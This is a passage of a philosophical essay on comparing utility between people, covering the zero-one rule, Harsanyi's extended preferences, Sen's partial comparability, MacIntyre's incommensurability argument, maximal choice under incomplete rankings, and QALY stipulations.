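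The other candidate is similarity between brain states, which Greaves and Lederman suggest a hedonist can use as a basis for comparisons. If Ann and Bob had exactly similar brains in exactly similar states, it would be strange to insist that her pain might still be ten times worse than his. Real brains differ, so a neuroscientist would have to find out which differences matter. She might look for a firing rate that rises with the pain people report. But people report pain on a scale from 0 to 10, and if Bob's 6 feels like Ann's 3, the same firing rate may go with different amounts of pain. Robbins's point about the blood test applies here too.

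Brain activity and behaviour could give us some evidence for comparing people's utility. If the same firing rate went with the same reports, facial expressions and willingness to pay for relief in thousands of people, the simplest explanation would be that it felt much the same to all of them. We accept similar reasoning when we conclude that other people feel pain at all. This reasoning wouldn't let us compare people's utility exactly, but it would give us reason to reject the Brahmin's claim to be ten times as capable of happiness. It is least helpful for creatures whose brains are unlike ours.

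### Comparing preferences

On the preference reading, it is much less clear that there is anything to discover. Ann and Bob each have their own preference ranking of outcomes and lotteries. Each ranking determines how large one of that person's gains is relative to another, but contains no information about the other person. Broome thinks this point alone has led a great many economists to abandon utilitarianism. They assume that well-being is preference satisfaction and that any measure of it must come from preferences, which leaves them with only the Pareto principle. In Broome's version, one state of affairs is better than another if somebody prefers it and nobody prefers the other. If Ann prefers X and Bob prefers Y, the principle doesn't rank X against Y. Almost every policy has losers, and he calls the resulting moral theory "very weak and fairly useless".

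Economists who wanted to give more advice than that proposed a compensation test. A policy passes if the winners could compensate the losers and still be better off, whether or not they do. If Bob would pay $300 to get Y and Ann would accept $200 for losing X, Y passes. Greaves and Lederman object that the test relies on an unstated interpersonal comparison, because it treats a dollar as worth the same to everybody, however rich. Bob may offer more only because he is richer.

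### The zero-one rule

If preferences don't contain a common unit, we could adopt one by convention. The best-known proposal is the zero-one rule, which assigns 0 to each person's worst outcome and 1 to her best, and uses her von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities for everything in between. Everyone's scale then has the same length, and we add people's utilities together.

To apply the rule, we have to decide which outcomes to include. Suppose a council can either pay for Hal's dialysis or repaint a bus shelter in a colour that Ivy and Jack slightly prefer. If we include only these two options, dialysis scores 1 for Hal and 0 each for Ivy and Jack. Repainting has the opposite scores, so it wins by 2 to 1.

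We can avoid this by including every life a person could lead, so that the colour of the bus shelter makes almost no difference to Ivy's score. But the rule can still give the wrong result. Suppose Fay and Gus are both in agony, and there is only enough painkiller for one. For each, the worst outcome is a life in agony. Gus finds a life without pain exactly as good as an 80% chance of his best possible life and a 20% chance of agony, so freedom from pain scores 0.8 for him. Fay finds it exactly as good as a 20% chance of her best possible life and an 80% chance of agony, so it scores only 0.2 for her. By the zero-one rule, the painkiller would do Gus four times as much good as it would do Fay.

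Fay's pain may be milder than Gus's, or she may be in just as much pain and differ from him only in badly wanting to compose great operas, while he wants little beyond peace and quiet. Suppose the pain is equal and that, in some common unit, freedom from it is worth 40 to each of them, while his best life is worth 50 and hers is worth 200. Their answers about gambles would be the same as if her pain were milder, since 40/50 is 0.8 for Gus and 40/200 is 0.2 for Fay. The rule would then give Fay's pain less weight because she has more to hope for. Even a weak drug that took Gus from 0 to 15 would score 0.3 and take precedence over ending Fay's pain completely.

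A defender of the rule can reply that the story assumes a common unit, and she denies that there is one. The philosopher Daniel Hausman took this reply seriously, and in 1995 he argued that the zero-one rule is the right method if we are comparing how far people's preferences are satisfied. Anyone who gets their top-ranked outcome has their preferences satisfied as fully as they can be. But he thought these comparisons give unacceptable results when we treat them as comparisons of well-being, so he concluded that well-being isn't the satisfaction of preferences.

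The woman from section 2 who never thought of learning to read shows why. If she has the life at the top of her ranking, she scores 1, the highest possible score. Appealing to informed preferences might lower her score, but it wouldn't change Fay's, because Fay isn't misinformed about anything. To resist Hausman, a preference theorist has to accept the verdict about Fay or find a better way to compare people's utility.

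Other conventions have similar problems. Greaves and Lederman describe one that counts places in a person's ranking, so that moving up three places is an equal gain for everyone. It works only if there are finitely many outcomes, and the results depend on how finely we divide them. If we replace "has a pet" with forty breeds of dog, and Ann ranks them all between illness and health while Bob ranks them all below both, curing Ann counts as a much bigger gain than before, even though she is no more eager to be well.

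### Preferences about being someone else

Harsanyi hoped to find the common unit in a wider range of preferences. For example, someone can prefer being Queen Victoria to being Spartacus. Such extended preferences rank combinations of a person's circumstances and characteristics, including her tastes. In Greaves and Lederman's example, Makena prefers meat and Laurence prefers fish. Makena may also have a preference between being herself eating fish and being Laurence, with his tastes, eating meat.

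If her extended preferences also cover lotteries, they yield a single utility scale for both lives. Suppose that, on her scale, being Makena is worth 10 with meat and 6 with fish, while being Laurence is worth 7 with meat and 9 with fish. Makena gains 4 from meat and Laurence gains 2 from fish, so a cook who can make only one dish should make meat. But someone else's extended preferences might put Makena's gain at 1 and Laurence's at 4, so we need to know whose preferences to use.

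Harsanyi answered that everyone has the same extended preferences. If one person would rather be adventurous and another would rather be quiet, something in their genes or upbringing has caused the difference. Harsanyi thought that once we include those causes in the description of each life, nothing remains that could make the two people disagree.

Broome (1993), in *A cause of preference is not an object of preference*, shows where this goes wrong. In one of his examples, a person's taste for comfort (*c*) over excitement (*e*) grows with her age (*t*). Either of these functions describes her preferences at every age:

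*U* = (*t*/100) log *c* + (1 − *t*/100) log *e*

*V* = log *c* + (100/*t* − 1) log *e*

*V* is *U* multiplied by 100/*t*, so at any age the two rank all combinations of comfort and excitement in the same way. If she has 100 units of comfort and 10 of excitement, and the logarithms are to base 10, then between the ages of 40 and 50 *U* rises from 1.4 to 1.5 while *V* falls from 3.5 to 3. Neither change shows whether she likes getting older or is better off for it, because in these functions age affects her preferences but isn't one of the things she has preferences about. The same is true if we replace age with whatever made Ann and Bob different, so a formula can correctly describe everybody's preferences without providing a common scale.

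Describing the causes doesn't make people agree either. Broome would rather be an academic, with an academic's values, than a financial adviser with a financial adviser's values. He knows that as an adviser he wouldn't care much about contributing to knowledge, but he cares about it now. He expects an adviser to have the opposite preference, and doubts that either of them is irrational or badly informed. In *Extended preferences* (Broome 1998), he concludes that people who think only preferences can tell us about well-being can't make interpersonal comparisons. He counts that against their view, since he has no doubt that we can compare people's well-being.

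Greaves and Lederman are more sympathetic to extended preferences. Matthew Adler, who developed Harsanyi's approach in *Extended preferences and interpersonal comparisons* (2014), treats a supposed preference for being Makena over being Laurence as a judgement about who is better off. If it were only a judgement, it couldn't be used to derive the comparison from preferences. Greaves and Lederman think it can be a real preference, since people often prefer things they know to be impossible for them.

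Their main objection is that extended preferences can conflict with the preference reading they were meant to rescue. They adapt Broome's example to Olga, who values scholarship, and Neil, who values high earnings. Olga prefers being an academic to being a banker, and Neil prefers the reverse. Suppose everyone agrees that Neil has more talent for scholarship and Olga has more for banking. Everyone would therefore rather be Neil the academic than Olga the academic, and Olga the banker than Neil the banker. If we respect each person's preferences about his or her own life, and also any preference that everyone shares, we get:

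- Olga is better off as an academic than as a banker, because she prefers it.
- Olga the banker is better off than Neil the banker, because everyone would rather be her.
- Neil is better off as a banker than as an academic, because he prefers it.
- Neil the academic is better off than Olga the academic, because everyone would rather be him.

So Olga is better off as an academic than as a banker, Olga the banker is better off than Neil the banker, Neil is better off as a banker than as an academic, and Neil the academic is better off than Olga the academic. These comparisons can't all be true, because together they imply that Olga the academic is better off than herself.

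The cycle depends on Olga and Neil disagreeing about each other's lives. Olga thinks so little of a banker's values that she would rather they were frustrated, even if she had them. Harsanyi could exclude this by requiring everyone to accept Neil's preferences about Neil's life. Greaves and Lederman reply that ordinary standards of rationality and full information don't require anyone to do so.

They consider two stricter standards. The first requires a rational person's preferences to follow the facts about who is better off, wherever there are such facts. But if rational people can still disagree about other comparisons, there will be hardly any such facts. If even one rational person thought education a curse, it would be false that educated people are better off, other things being equal. The second standard requires rational people to agree completely. But then we can't work out what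 Olga would rationally prefer without knowing what everybody else would. The account becomes circular, because one life is better than another because rational people prefer it, and people are rational only if they prefer the better life.

Greaves and Lederman suggest that preference theorists might do better to treat the strength of a desire as a basic fact, which people's rankings don't determine. We say, for example, that one child wants an extra scoop of ice cream more than another does. If that is literally true, the preference reading has a common unit. It also has Robbins's problem, because we couldn't find out how strong each child's desire is from choices alone.

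### Comparing goods

A list theorist can look at people's circumstances instead. If years of schooling are on the list, she can count Ann's and Bob's without asking how either of them feels about school. But she still needs weights for the goods, just as she did to work out one person's total. Suppose a council can either give Ann three more years of schooling or help Bob make two close friends. Ann would gain more if a friendship is worth one year of schooling (3 to 2), but Bob would gain more if it is worth two (4 to 3).

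The theorist has to supply the weights, and they apply to everyone. On this reading, neither Ann's preferences nor Bob's can determine the weights. How Ann's gain compares with Bob's therefore depends on how much each good counts relative to the others. Broome doubts that these relative weights are exact. He thinks some lives are objectively better than others, but that no objective scale ranks every amount of one good against every amount of another. If he is right, there may be no fact about whether Ann or Bob gains more, even though we know exactly what each gets.

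Some goods also bring back the earlier difficulties. If pleasure is on the list, the theorist has to compare pleasures between people, just as a hedonist does. Friendships are easy to count, but it is hard to say whether Ann's are as deep as Bob's. A theorist who thinks that different things are good for children and for adults needs a further reason to equate a unit of a child's good with a unit of an adult's.

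### Ranking with a range of weights

In 1970, Sen pointed out that we can often compare total welfare without a single exchange rate between people's utilities. He gave the example of Nero, who enjoyed himself while Rome burned. We can say that the Romans' total welfare fell without knowing exactly how Nero's pleasure compares with anyone else's suffering. If he gained 100 units and a million other Romans lost 10 each, one of his units would have to be worth more than 100,000 of theirs for the total to rise.

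Sen called this partial comparability. We choose a range of weights and rank one option above another only if its total is larger under every weight in that range. Suppose one of Bob's units is worth between half and two of Ann's, and we add a policy Z that gives Ann 4 and Bob 9.

| Policy | Ann, Bob | Total if *k* = 0.5 | Total if *k* = 1 | Total if *k* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 5, 5 | 7.5 | 10 | 15 |
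| Y | 2, 7 | 5.5 | 9 | 16 |
| Z | 4, 9 | 8.5 | 13 | 22 |

Z has a larger total than X at both ends of the range, and therefore throughout it, because the totals change at a steady rate as *k* changes. The Pareto principle couldn't rank Z and X, because Ann is worse off under Z. X has a larger total than Y at one end of the range and a smaller one at the other, so we can't rank those two. If we learned enough to narrow the range to between 0.8 and 1.2, X would have the larger total throughout. Permitting every positive weight would return us to rankings that need no comparisons between people, while permitting only one would give us the full utilitarian ranking.

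Pivato's *Approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being* (2010) models a similar idea mathematically. It uses an incomplete ranking of people's combined mental and physical states, in which only some pairs of states are comparable. Pivato argues that this fits our intuitions about comparing different people, and about comparing one person with herself after her psychology has changed.

Partial comparability still requires a reason to exclude some weights, and the three readings differ in how good a reason they provide. A hedonist can say that Ann's and Bob's brains are too similar for his pains to be a hundred times as intense as hers. A list theorist can reject weights on which a single friendship outweighs a whole education. A preference theorist who relies only on the two rankings has no such reason, because changing *k* from 1 to 100 changes neither Ann's preferences nor Bob's.

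## Which verdicts survive when utility has several readings

Faced with difficulties like these, some philosophers have concluded that nobody could follow the instruction to maximise utility. MacIntyre (1981), in *After Virtue*, argued for this conclusion against Bentham and Mill. Drinking Guinness is pleasant, and so is swimming at Crane's Beach, but MacIntyre denied that these are two ways of producing the same state of mind. A soldier's happiness isn't the same as a monk's either, so a young man who is choosing between the army and a monastery learns nothing from the advice to do whatever makes him happiest. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

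1. Pleasures, and kinds of happiness, differ in kind.
2. There is no common scale, of quantity or of quality, on which to rank them.
3. Maximising happiness requires such a scale.
4. So "the greatest happiness of the greatest number" has no clear content.

MacIntyre relies on the third premise without stating it. He called the greatest happiness a "pseudo-concept" that people can use for various ideological purposes. He granted that utilitarians had done good with it, such as in public health and in extending the vote, but he thought this didn't make it any less of a fiction.

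Many analytic philosophers never engaged closely with *After Virtue*. Angier, in *MacIntyre's After Virtue at 40*, thinks its brusque treatment of subjects such as rights gave them an excuse. But its argument about utility is clear enough to test one premise at a time.

### Guinness and swimming

Hedonists who think pleasure is a single feeling can reject the first premise. On their view, a cold, salty swim and a bitter glass of Guinness each contain some amount of pleasantness, as two very different cakes each contain some amount of sugar. Parfit could find no such shared feeling, but his preference-hedonist doesn't need one, because she can compare the swim and the drink by how much the person wants each while it lasts.

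Even if pleasures do differ in kind, the second premise doesn't follow. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, some philosophers call two things "incommensurable" when we can compare them but can't say precisely, or at all, by how much one exceeds the other. Others mean that we can't even rank them. The word comes from Greek geometry, where it has the weaker meaning. No unit goes a whole number of times into both the side and the diagonal of a square, but the diagonal is obviously longer. Sen (2016), in *Reason and Justice*, says that someone who loves bananas and hates apples has no trouble choosing between them, though she has no unit in which to measure both. MacIntyre needs the stronger meaning, but his example of the Guinness and the swim supports only the weaker one.

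Meynell, in *MacIntyre on Morality*, accepts that happiness comes in different kinds and nobody can measure it exactly, but he denies that this makes comparison hopeless. It is often silly to ask whether one enjoyed the zoo more than a walk in the country, but a raging toothache is certainly more unpleasant than a few prods from the dentist. He also thinks the example of the soldier and the monk is misleading because it is about people in general. A counsellor who knows a particular young man may have excellent reason to think he would be wretched in the army. Meynell once badly wanted to be a professional musician, but he is certain he has been happier as an academic.

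These examples show that some pleasures and pains of different kinds can be ranked, which MacIntyre could accept, since he said only that they are incommensurable "to a large degree". The hard case is a young man who would be equally suited to both lives. Meynell is sure there aren't many such people, though he gives no evidence. A utilitarian would meet hard cases more often than a counsellor does, because she compares totals, and two policies can be close even if everybody affected finds their own choices easy. (Some of Meynell's other examples, such as ethnic cleansing, don't test the premise well, because he condemns it for its unfairness as well as for the unhappiness it causes.)

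A preference theorist would say that MacIntyre should have looked for the scale in people's preferences. Someone can prefer the swim to the Guinness even if the two have nothing in common, and her choices among gambles can show how strongly she prefers it. But von Neumann and Morgenstern's method works only if she can compare any two options, and the young man may have no preference between the army and the monastery. This reply also gives up Bentham's theory, because it gives content to "maximise preference satisfaction", whereas MacIntyre was attacking "maximise happiness". The preference theorist can't justify the change just by saying that all value comes from human attitudes. The philosopher James Lenman argues that the most plausible versions of that view don't make preferences the only thing that determines value.

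Richard Yetter Chappell would reject MacIntyre's framing of the question. He holds that "utility" simply means well-being, or what is worth caring about for a person's own sake, and that hedonism is one theory of what this consists in. If he is right, MacIntyre could show at most that hedonism is false. Happiness might be too varied to add up, but that would be a reason to look for a better theory of well-being. However, the better theory might have the same problem. An objective list theorist has to compare goods such as knowledge and friendship, and MacIntyre could also ask her what scale she uses.

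Sen (1985), in *The Standard of Living*, calls these two kinds of plurality competitive and constitutive. Plurality is competitive when we have several rival accounts of how well someone is living, such as pleasure and preference satisfaction. It is constitutive when a single account has several components, such as Mill's higher and lower pleasures or the goods on a list. MacIntyre's argument is about constitutive plurality, while the disagreement between the three readings is competitive. But both leave us with several rankings of the same options, and we can ask what follows if we can't combine them.

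### Four ways to spend a legacy

Suppose a town has inherited some money and could spend it on a free cinema (A), a tax rebate that most residents have asked for (B), an evening college (C) or a car park for the town hall (D). Let's set aside the problems of scale and interpersonal units for now, and assume that each reading of utility gives every option a definite total.

| Option | Hedonic total | Preference total | List total |
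|---|---|---|---|
| A: cinema | 10 | 6 | 5 |
| B: rebate | 7 | 9 | 6 |
| C: college | 6 | 7 | 9 |
| D: car park | 5 | 5 | 4 |

The car park has the lowest total on every reading, so it is determinately the worst option. None of the other three is determinately better than another, because the cinema is best on the hedonic reading, the rebate on the preference reading and the college on the list reading.

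We can't break the deadlock by adding up each row, because the columns are in different units and we would first have to decide how much weight each reading gets. With equal weights, the cinema gets 21 and the rebate and the college get 22 each. If hedonic points count double, the cinema wins with 31, against 29 for the rebate and 28 for the college.

So the instruction to maximise utility has some content, since it forbids the car park. That matters if the council will build the car park unless somebody objects. The instruction would still forbid it if we changed some of the numbers. Suppose the cinema shows terrible films, so its list total is 3 instead of 5. The car park is then no longer determinately worst, because it beats the cinema on the list reading. But the rebate and the college still beat the car park on all three readings, and one such alternative is enough to rule it out.

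The more readings we admit, the fewer verdicts survive. If three readings ranked options independently, they would all put a given pair in the same order only one time in four, and five readings would do so only one time in 16. Real readings are far from independent, because people tend to want what they enjoy, and in the surveys by Benjamin and his colleagues they usually chose the option they expected to make them happier. But there are more than three readings, since each of the three is a family of theories.

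### Best and maximal

Sen (1981), in *Plural Utility*, proposed treating utility as a vector, an ordered list of numbers such as (10, 6, 5), instead of a single number. He later took a similar approach to the things people manage to do and be, such as being well nourished. *Sen on well-being* (2011) quotes his remark that such a vector becomes a single measure of well-being only through a "valuation function", which assigns a number to each vector. But we can rank some vectors without choosing a valuation function. If one vector is higher in some components and lower in none, it is better on any valuation that counts every component as a good.

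It may seem impossible to maximise something that isn't a single number. Sen's answer in *Reason and Justice* is that two different ideas are easy to confuse. An option is optimal, or best, if it is at least as good as every alternative. It is maximal if no alternative is better than it. Gray, in *Optimization and Maximization*, writes the set of maximal options as

*M*(*S*, ≻) = {*x* ∈ *S* : for every *y* ∈ *S*, *y* ⊁ *x*}

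where *S* contains the available options, and *y* ≻ *x* means that *y* is better than *x*. Every optimal option is maximal, but not the other way round. In the town's case, the cinema, the rebate and the college are all maximal, and none of them is optimal. If we could rank every pair, the maximal options would also be the optimal ones and the distinction wouldn't matter.

MacIntyre's third premise is wrong because someone who chooses a maximal option has fully met the ranking's requirements, and she doesn't need a scale that ranks every option against every other. But she gets less guidance than Bentham promised. Utility rules out only one of the town's four options and gives no reason to pick one of the remaining three over another.

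Sen illustrates this with Ashraf, who is fighting a terrorist group in West Asia. The group has threatened to destroy the ancient city of Nineveh, without killing anyone, and also to kill a thousand people somewhere else. Ashraf can prevent only one of these. Sen thinks Ashraf might reason as carefully as anyone could and still be unable to rank them, even as equally bad. He would still know that losing Nineveh is better than losing all of Syria. If acting on any other threat would let something worse happen, he would have good reason to prevent one of these two, but no obligation to prevent either one in particular.

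Sen distinguishes two reasons why a ranking might have gaps. Incompleteness is assertive if the reasoning is finished and the two options really are unranked. It is tentative if more information or thought might settle the matter. A person who believes that "utility" has no single correct meaning should regard the gaps between the cinema, the rebate and the college as assertive. For Chappell they are tentative, because one theory of well-being is correct and we might find out which. Sen (1997) observes in *Maximization and the Act of Choice* that people may have to choose whether or not they have finished judging, and he thinks they should choose a maximal option in either case. Buridan's ass starved because it couldn't work out which of two haystacks was better. One of them probably was, but eating either would have been better than starving. A council that debated theories of well-being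 until the car park was built by default would make the same mistake.

### A set of utility functions

A theorem about lotteries gives a reason to think that a ranking with gaps is not just a confused ranking. Lloyd Shapley and Manel Baucells had a version in 1998, and Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok published the theorem in 2004. Danan, Gajdos and Tallon state it for a finite number of outcomes in *Harsanyi's aggregation theorem with incomplete preferences* (2014).

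The theorem keeps most of the axioms of expected utility theory. The ranking must be transitive, and every lottery must be at least as good as itself. Mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, at the same odds, must not change how they compare, a condition called independence. The ranking must also be continuous, so that a comparison that holds all the way along a series of lotteries still holds at its limit. But we no longer require that any two lotteries can be compared. A ranking satisfies these axioms exactly when there is a set *U* of utility functions such that, for any lotteries *p* and *q*,

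*p* is at least as good as *q* if and only if E*ₚ*[*u*] ≥ E*_q*[*u*] for every *u* in *U*

where E*ₚ*[*u*] is the expected value of *u* in lottery *p*. The set is convex, which means that it also contains every weighted average of its members. If the ranking is complete, a single function is enough, and we are back with von Neumann and Morgenstern.

A committee whose members each have a complete ranking might declare one lottery at least as good as another only when every member agrees. The theorem implies that any ranking with gaps that satisfies the axioms could have come from such a committee, and that any such committee would produce a ranking that satisfies them. So a council that declares one option better only when all three readings support it isn't being inconsistent, and gives up only completeness.

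The theorem also gives the council more verdicts than the table does, if the totals are cardinal. Suppose someone suggests a music festival with totals of 7.5, 6 and 6.5. None of the other options (the cinema, the rebate and the college) beats it on all three readings, so it is maximal. But tossing a coin between the cinema and the college has expected totals of 8, 6.5 and 7, which are higher than the festival's on every reading, so the council should not choose the festival if it is allowed to toss coins. The philosopher Isaac Levi proposed a stricter rule than Sen's, on which we may choose an option only if it has the highest total on at least one admissible weighting. This rule excludes the festival even if the council can't toss coins, because on any weighting either the cinema or the college scores higher.

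However, we can't use the theorem to discover what the readings are. Different sets of functions can represent the same ranking, and we can't tell from the ranking whether the functions are meanings of a word, rival theories or one person's changing moods. In addition, *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom* reports that a standard continuity condition doesn't guarantee that such a set exists when the space of lotteries has uncountably many dimensions, but this limit doesn't matter for a town council's decisions.

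### A slightly better cinema

The cinema and the college are not equally good. If they were, any improvement to the cinema would make it better than the college. Suppose the council adds more comfortable seats, which raises the cinema's totals to 10.1, 6.1 and 5.1. The cinema is then better than it was on every reading, but it still isn't determinately better than the college, which remains ahead on the preference and list readings.

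Philosophers call this the small-improvement argument, and they also use it where there are no numbers. In an example from Gray, someone thinks neither saving a human life nor winning a sum of money is better than the other. She would prefer a slightly larger prize to the original one, but she needn't prefer it to saving the life. Likewise, MacIntyre's young man wouldn't settle on the monastery because the food there had improved. But a sceptic could say the young man just doesn't know which life is better for him. If he thinks one life may be far better than the other, slightly better food won't settle which to choose, even though there is a correct answer. The argument is decisive about the cinema only because we have stipulated its totals on every reading.

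Philosophers disagree about how two options are related when neither is better and they are not equally good. Joseph Raz thought that such options are incomparable. On his view, it isn't true that the cinema is better than the college, worse than it, or equally good, and nothing more can be said about how they compare. Sen takes a similar view, and emphasises that every question about such a pair has a definite answer, because "the cinema is at least as good as the college" is false, and so is the reverse.

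Broome thinks that most such cases involve vagueness. In a series of possible colleges running from dreadful to superb, the dreadful one is worse than the cinema and the superb one is better, but somewhere in the middle it is hard to say. Broome thinks that in this zone it is indeterminate whether the college is better, as it is indeterminate whether a man who is losing his hair is bald yet. He argues from the zone's blurred edges. Near the upper edge, it is false that the cinema is better than the college, but not false that the college is better than the cinema. Broome holds that the college is then better. If so, a zone of true incomparability would need perfectly sharp edges, which is hard to believe. His critics deny that the college must be better just because the opposite claim is false.

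Ruth Chang holds that two things can be on a par, which is a fourth way to compare besides better, worse and equal. Her example is the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. She imagines a series of sculptors, each slightly better than the last, that leads from a terrible one called Talentlessi to Michelangelo. Mozart was more creative than Talentlessi, so those two are comparable. Chang thinks that such a small difference between two sculptors can't make one comparable with Mozart and the other not, so Mozart and Michelangelo must be comparable too. Neither was more creative, and they weren't equal, since a small improvement in one wouldn't make him the more creative. She concludes that they are on a par. But her argument resembles the one that no man ever goes bald because losing a single hair can't make him bald, and it may fail for the same reason.

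If the three readings are admissible meanings of "utility", Broome's diagnosis fits best. "The cinema produces more utility than the college" is true on one reading and false on the other two, so it is indeterminate. But on each reading the two options have different totals, so it is determinately true that one of them produces more utility, though it is indeterminate which. Greaves's account of indeterminacy implies this odd-sounding result. Raz's diagnosis suits a list theorist who thinks that the goods on her list have no exact weights. On all three diagnoses, the town may choose any of A, B and C when it has only one choice to make.

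### Trading down

Things can go wrong when choices are made in sequence. Suppose the council has chosen the cinema, and a developer offers to build the college instead. The two are unranked, so the council may accept. The developer then offers to replace the college with a smaller cinema, with totals of 8, 4 and 3. This is worse than the college on the preference and list readings but better on the hedonic one, so the council may accept again. Finally, he offers the car park, with totals of 5, 5 and 4. This is worse than the smaller cinema on the hedonic reading but better on the other two, so the council may accept that too.

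The council never exchanged an option for a worse one. Yet it went from totals of 10, 6 and 5 to totals of 5, 5 and 4, and ended up with the one option it was forbidden to choose at the start. Every step was permissible, but a utilitarian can't conclude from this that nothing has gone wrong, because she judges choices by their results. On every reading, the result is worse than if the council had kept the cinema.

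If the council knows what the developer will offer, it can choose between whole plans. Accepting all three offers leads to the car park, which is worse than keeping the cinema, so the council should turn down at least one. But real councils often don't know what offers are coming.

A council that can't foresee its later choices could instead refuse anything worse than an option it has already given up. Having given up the cinema, it wouldn't accept the smaller cinema. This rule should trouble a utilitarian because it makes the decision depend on history. A neighbouring town that had started with the college could accept the smaller cinema, although both towns face the same choice with the same consequences.

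The council could also refuse every exchange unless the new option is determinately better. It would then never finish with anything determinately worse than an option it had turned down, because that option was not determinately better than what the council had at the time, and every later exchange was an improvement. The drawback is that the outcome depends heavily on where the council starts. Between the college and the cinema, it will keep whichever it has first.

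A final remedy is to choose one reading, or one set of weights for all three, and apply it to every exchange. If no exchange lowers the weighted total, the council can't finish with a lower total than it began with. The car park has a lower total than the cinema whatever the weights, so no single set of weights would permit all three exchanges. This remedy is natural for someone who accepts Broome's diagnosis, since we often make a vague word precise for some purpose and then keep to that meaning. But it also ranks all the options, apart from ties, so the council would need a reason for the weights it picked.

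### Adding scales and units

So far we have taken the totals in the table for granted. If the scale of utility and the exchange rate between people can also vary, some of the verdicts may no longer hold, including the one against the car park. Whether they hold depends on who gains and who loses. Suppose the town has only two residents, Ann and Bob. On the hedonic reading the cinema has a total of 10 and the car park 5, but each total could be split between Ann and Bob in many ways.

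| Pleasure for Ann and Bob | If the exchange rate varies | If we stretch one shared scale |
|---|---|---|
| Cinema 6 and 4; car park 3 and 2 | Cinema always ahead | Cinema always ahead |
| Cinema 3 and 7; car park 4 and 1 | Cinema ahead if one of Bob's units is worth more than a sixth of one of Ann's | Cinema always ahead |
| Cinema 10 and 0; car park 2 and 3 | Cinema ahead if one of Bob's units is worth less than about 2.7 of Ann's | Car park can move ahead |

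In the first row both people are better off with the cinema, so it wins however we change the numbers, provided we keep each person's options in the same order. In the second row Ann is worse off with the cinema, but it still wins if she and Bob share a scale, however we stretch that scale. This is because the happier person has 7 with the cinema and 4 with the car park, and the less happy one has 3 and 1. In the third row the cinema's advantage comes entirely from one very high score. If we take cube roots, which shrink high scores the most, the car park wins by 2.7 to 2.2.

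If we may rescale each person's utility separately, only the verdict in the first row is secure. That verdict is determinate only if it is also secure on the preference and list readings. A utilitarian would then be left with little more than the Pareto principle, applied on every reading at once.

Danan and colleagues show how widely society's ranking can vary between this extreme and a complete ranking. They extend Harsanyi's theorem to people whose own rankings have gaps, so that each person has a set of utility functions instead of one. Suppose society's ranking satisfies the same axioms as the individuals' rankings and follows them whenever they all agree. Then, given a further technical condition, every utility function in society's set is a weighted sum of functions taken from the individuals' sets. Because the axioms don't determine the weights, society's ranking can be complete even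 if nobody's own ranking is, or it can cover only the cases on which everyone agrees, even if each person can rank everything.

The weights can also depend on which utility functions we add up. In one of their examples, the first person has a weight of ¾ and the second ¼ when we use one of the second person's utility functions, but the weights are swapped when we use another. This dependence fits utility with several readings, because the rate at which we exchange Ann's pleasure for Bob's may differ from the rate at which we exchange the strength of her preferences for the strength of his. So we shouldn't assume that every exchange rate can go with every reading.

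The preference reading could remove most of the verdicts by itself, because all the readings can agree about a pair of options only if each of them ranks it. If a preference theorist has no reason to exclude any exchange rate between different people's preferences, his reading ranks two options only when nobody's preferences conflict. He couldn't say whether the Romans lost more than Nero gained when Rome burned. There would then be no determinate verdict about the fire, even if the hedonist and the list theorist were sure of theirs, and MacIntyre would be right about nearly every question of policy.

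But this version of the preference reading may not be admissible. People who talk about well-being take it to be obvious that the fire harmed the Romans more than it benefited Nero, and an exchange rate that makes his enjoyment outweigh a city's suffering doesn't fit that use of the word. Robbins might object that we would be writing a moral convention into the word's meaning and presenting it as a discovery. But we needn't claim a discovery, because admissibility depends on how people use the word, and a convention is part of that use. Excluding the most extreme exchange rates still leaves a range of them, as in Sen's partial comparability, so it achieves less than Bentham wanted.

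The range of exchange rates matters less when a choice is more lopsided. Suppose a vaccination campaign gives 10,000 people a sore arm and spares 100 of them smallpox. Depending on the reading, the scale and the exchange rate, one case of smallpox might be as bad as anything from a thousand to a million sore arms. The campaign then prevents harm equivalent to at least 100,000 sore arms and causes 10,000, so vaccination is better on every estimate. Public health, one of the causes in which MacIntyre admitted that utilitarians had done good, offers many choices like this one. The health service that has to choose between a hip and a heart replacement may not have such a clear answer. If the new heart does 10% more good on one admissible combination of reading, scale and exchange rate, and the new hip does 10% more good on another, then neither operation produces determinately more utility,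 and the service may choose either.

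## Ways of settling on a single measure

A health service or town council that may pick any of several options still has to pick one, and an agency that makes thousands of such choices would rather use a single number. It could get one by showing that one reading of utility is true, adopting one reading for the task at hand, combining the readings into an index, or treating them as rival hypotheses and weighting each by its probability.

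### Arguing that one reading is true

Arguments about well-being do eliminate some theories. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an angry adolescent whose mother won't let him go to a nightclub. He holds a gun to his own head and at that moment wants to pull the trigger to get back at her. If a person's life goes best when he gets whatever he wants at the moment, the boy should shoot. Hardly anyone accepts that conclusion, and most desire theorists reject it too, so the simplest version of the preference reading fails.

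Arguments between the three families are harder to settle. In a case adapted from one of Crisp's, two lives feel the same from the inside, except that the second has one extra moment of mild pleasure at the end. The first person has real friends and real achievements. The second has been attached since birth to a machine that plays her a recording of the first person's experiences. Hedonism implies that the second life is slightly better. Many people find this incredible, and their reaction can't be explained by a worry that the machine might break down or by a dislike of change, as refusals of Nozick's machine might be.

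Intuitions about these machines are not very stable, though. Dan Weijers reported in 2014 that many people who wouldn't plug in themselves would choose the machine for someone else. Crisp calls the debate a stand-off and thinks philosophers are wrong to dismiss hedonism after a quick look at the experience machine. To settle the debate, they would have to know how far to trust their deepest convictions about value, and he thinks they are further from knowing this than many would like to believe.

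Winning the argument wouldn't produce a number either, because the winner would still need a common unit or a set of weights.

### Choosing a measure for a purpose

A health agency can't wait for that argument to end, so it can stipulate that, for its purposes, the benefit of a treatment is the number of QALYs it adds, using values from surveys of the general public. Greaves defended a similar stipulation by Harsanyi, but Harsanyi was only choosing a scale for a ranking that everyone accepted, while the agency is also choosing the ranking.

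In the earlier example, treating people who had trouble walking gained more QALYs than treating people with depression when QALYs were based on the public's preferences, but fewer when they were based on patients' experience. An agency that defines QALYs by the public's preferences can truthfully say that treating people who have trouble walking produces more QALYs. It can't say that this does more good, because the other definition would have reversed the answer. If a depressed patient complains, the agency has to defend its definition. It might say that taxpayers should decide how to value what they pay for, or that anyone can check its arithmetic. These may be good reasons for choosing the definition, but they aren't evidence about how well anyone's life is going.

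The agency also has to remember that it has given up measuring well-being. If its officials start describing QALYs as amounts of well-being, they will repeat the mistake Broome found in economists' use of "utility".

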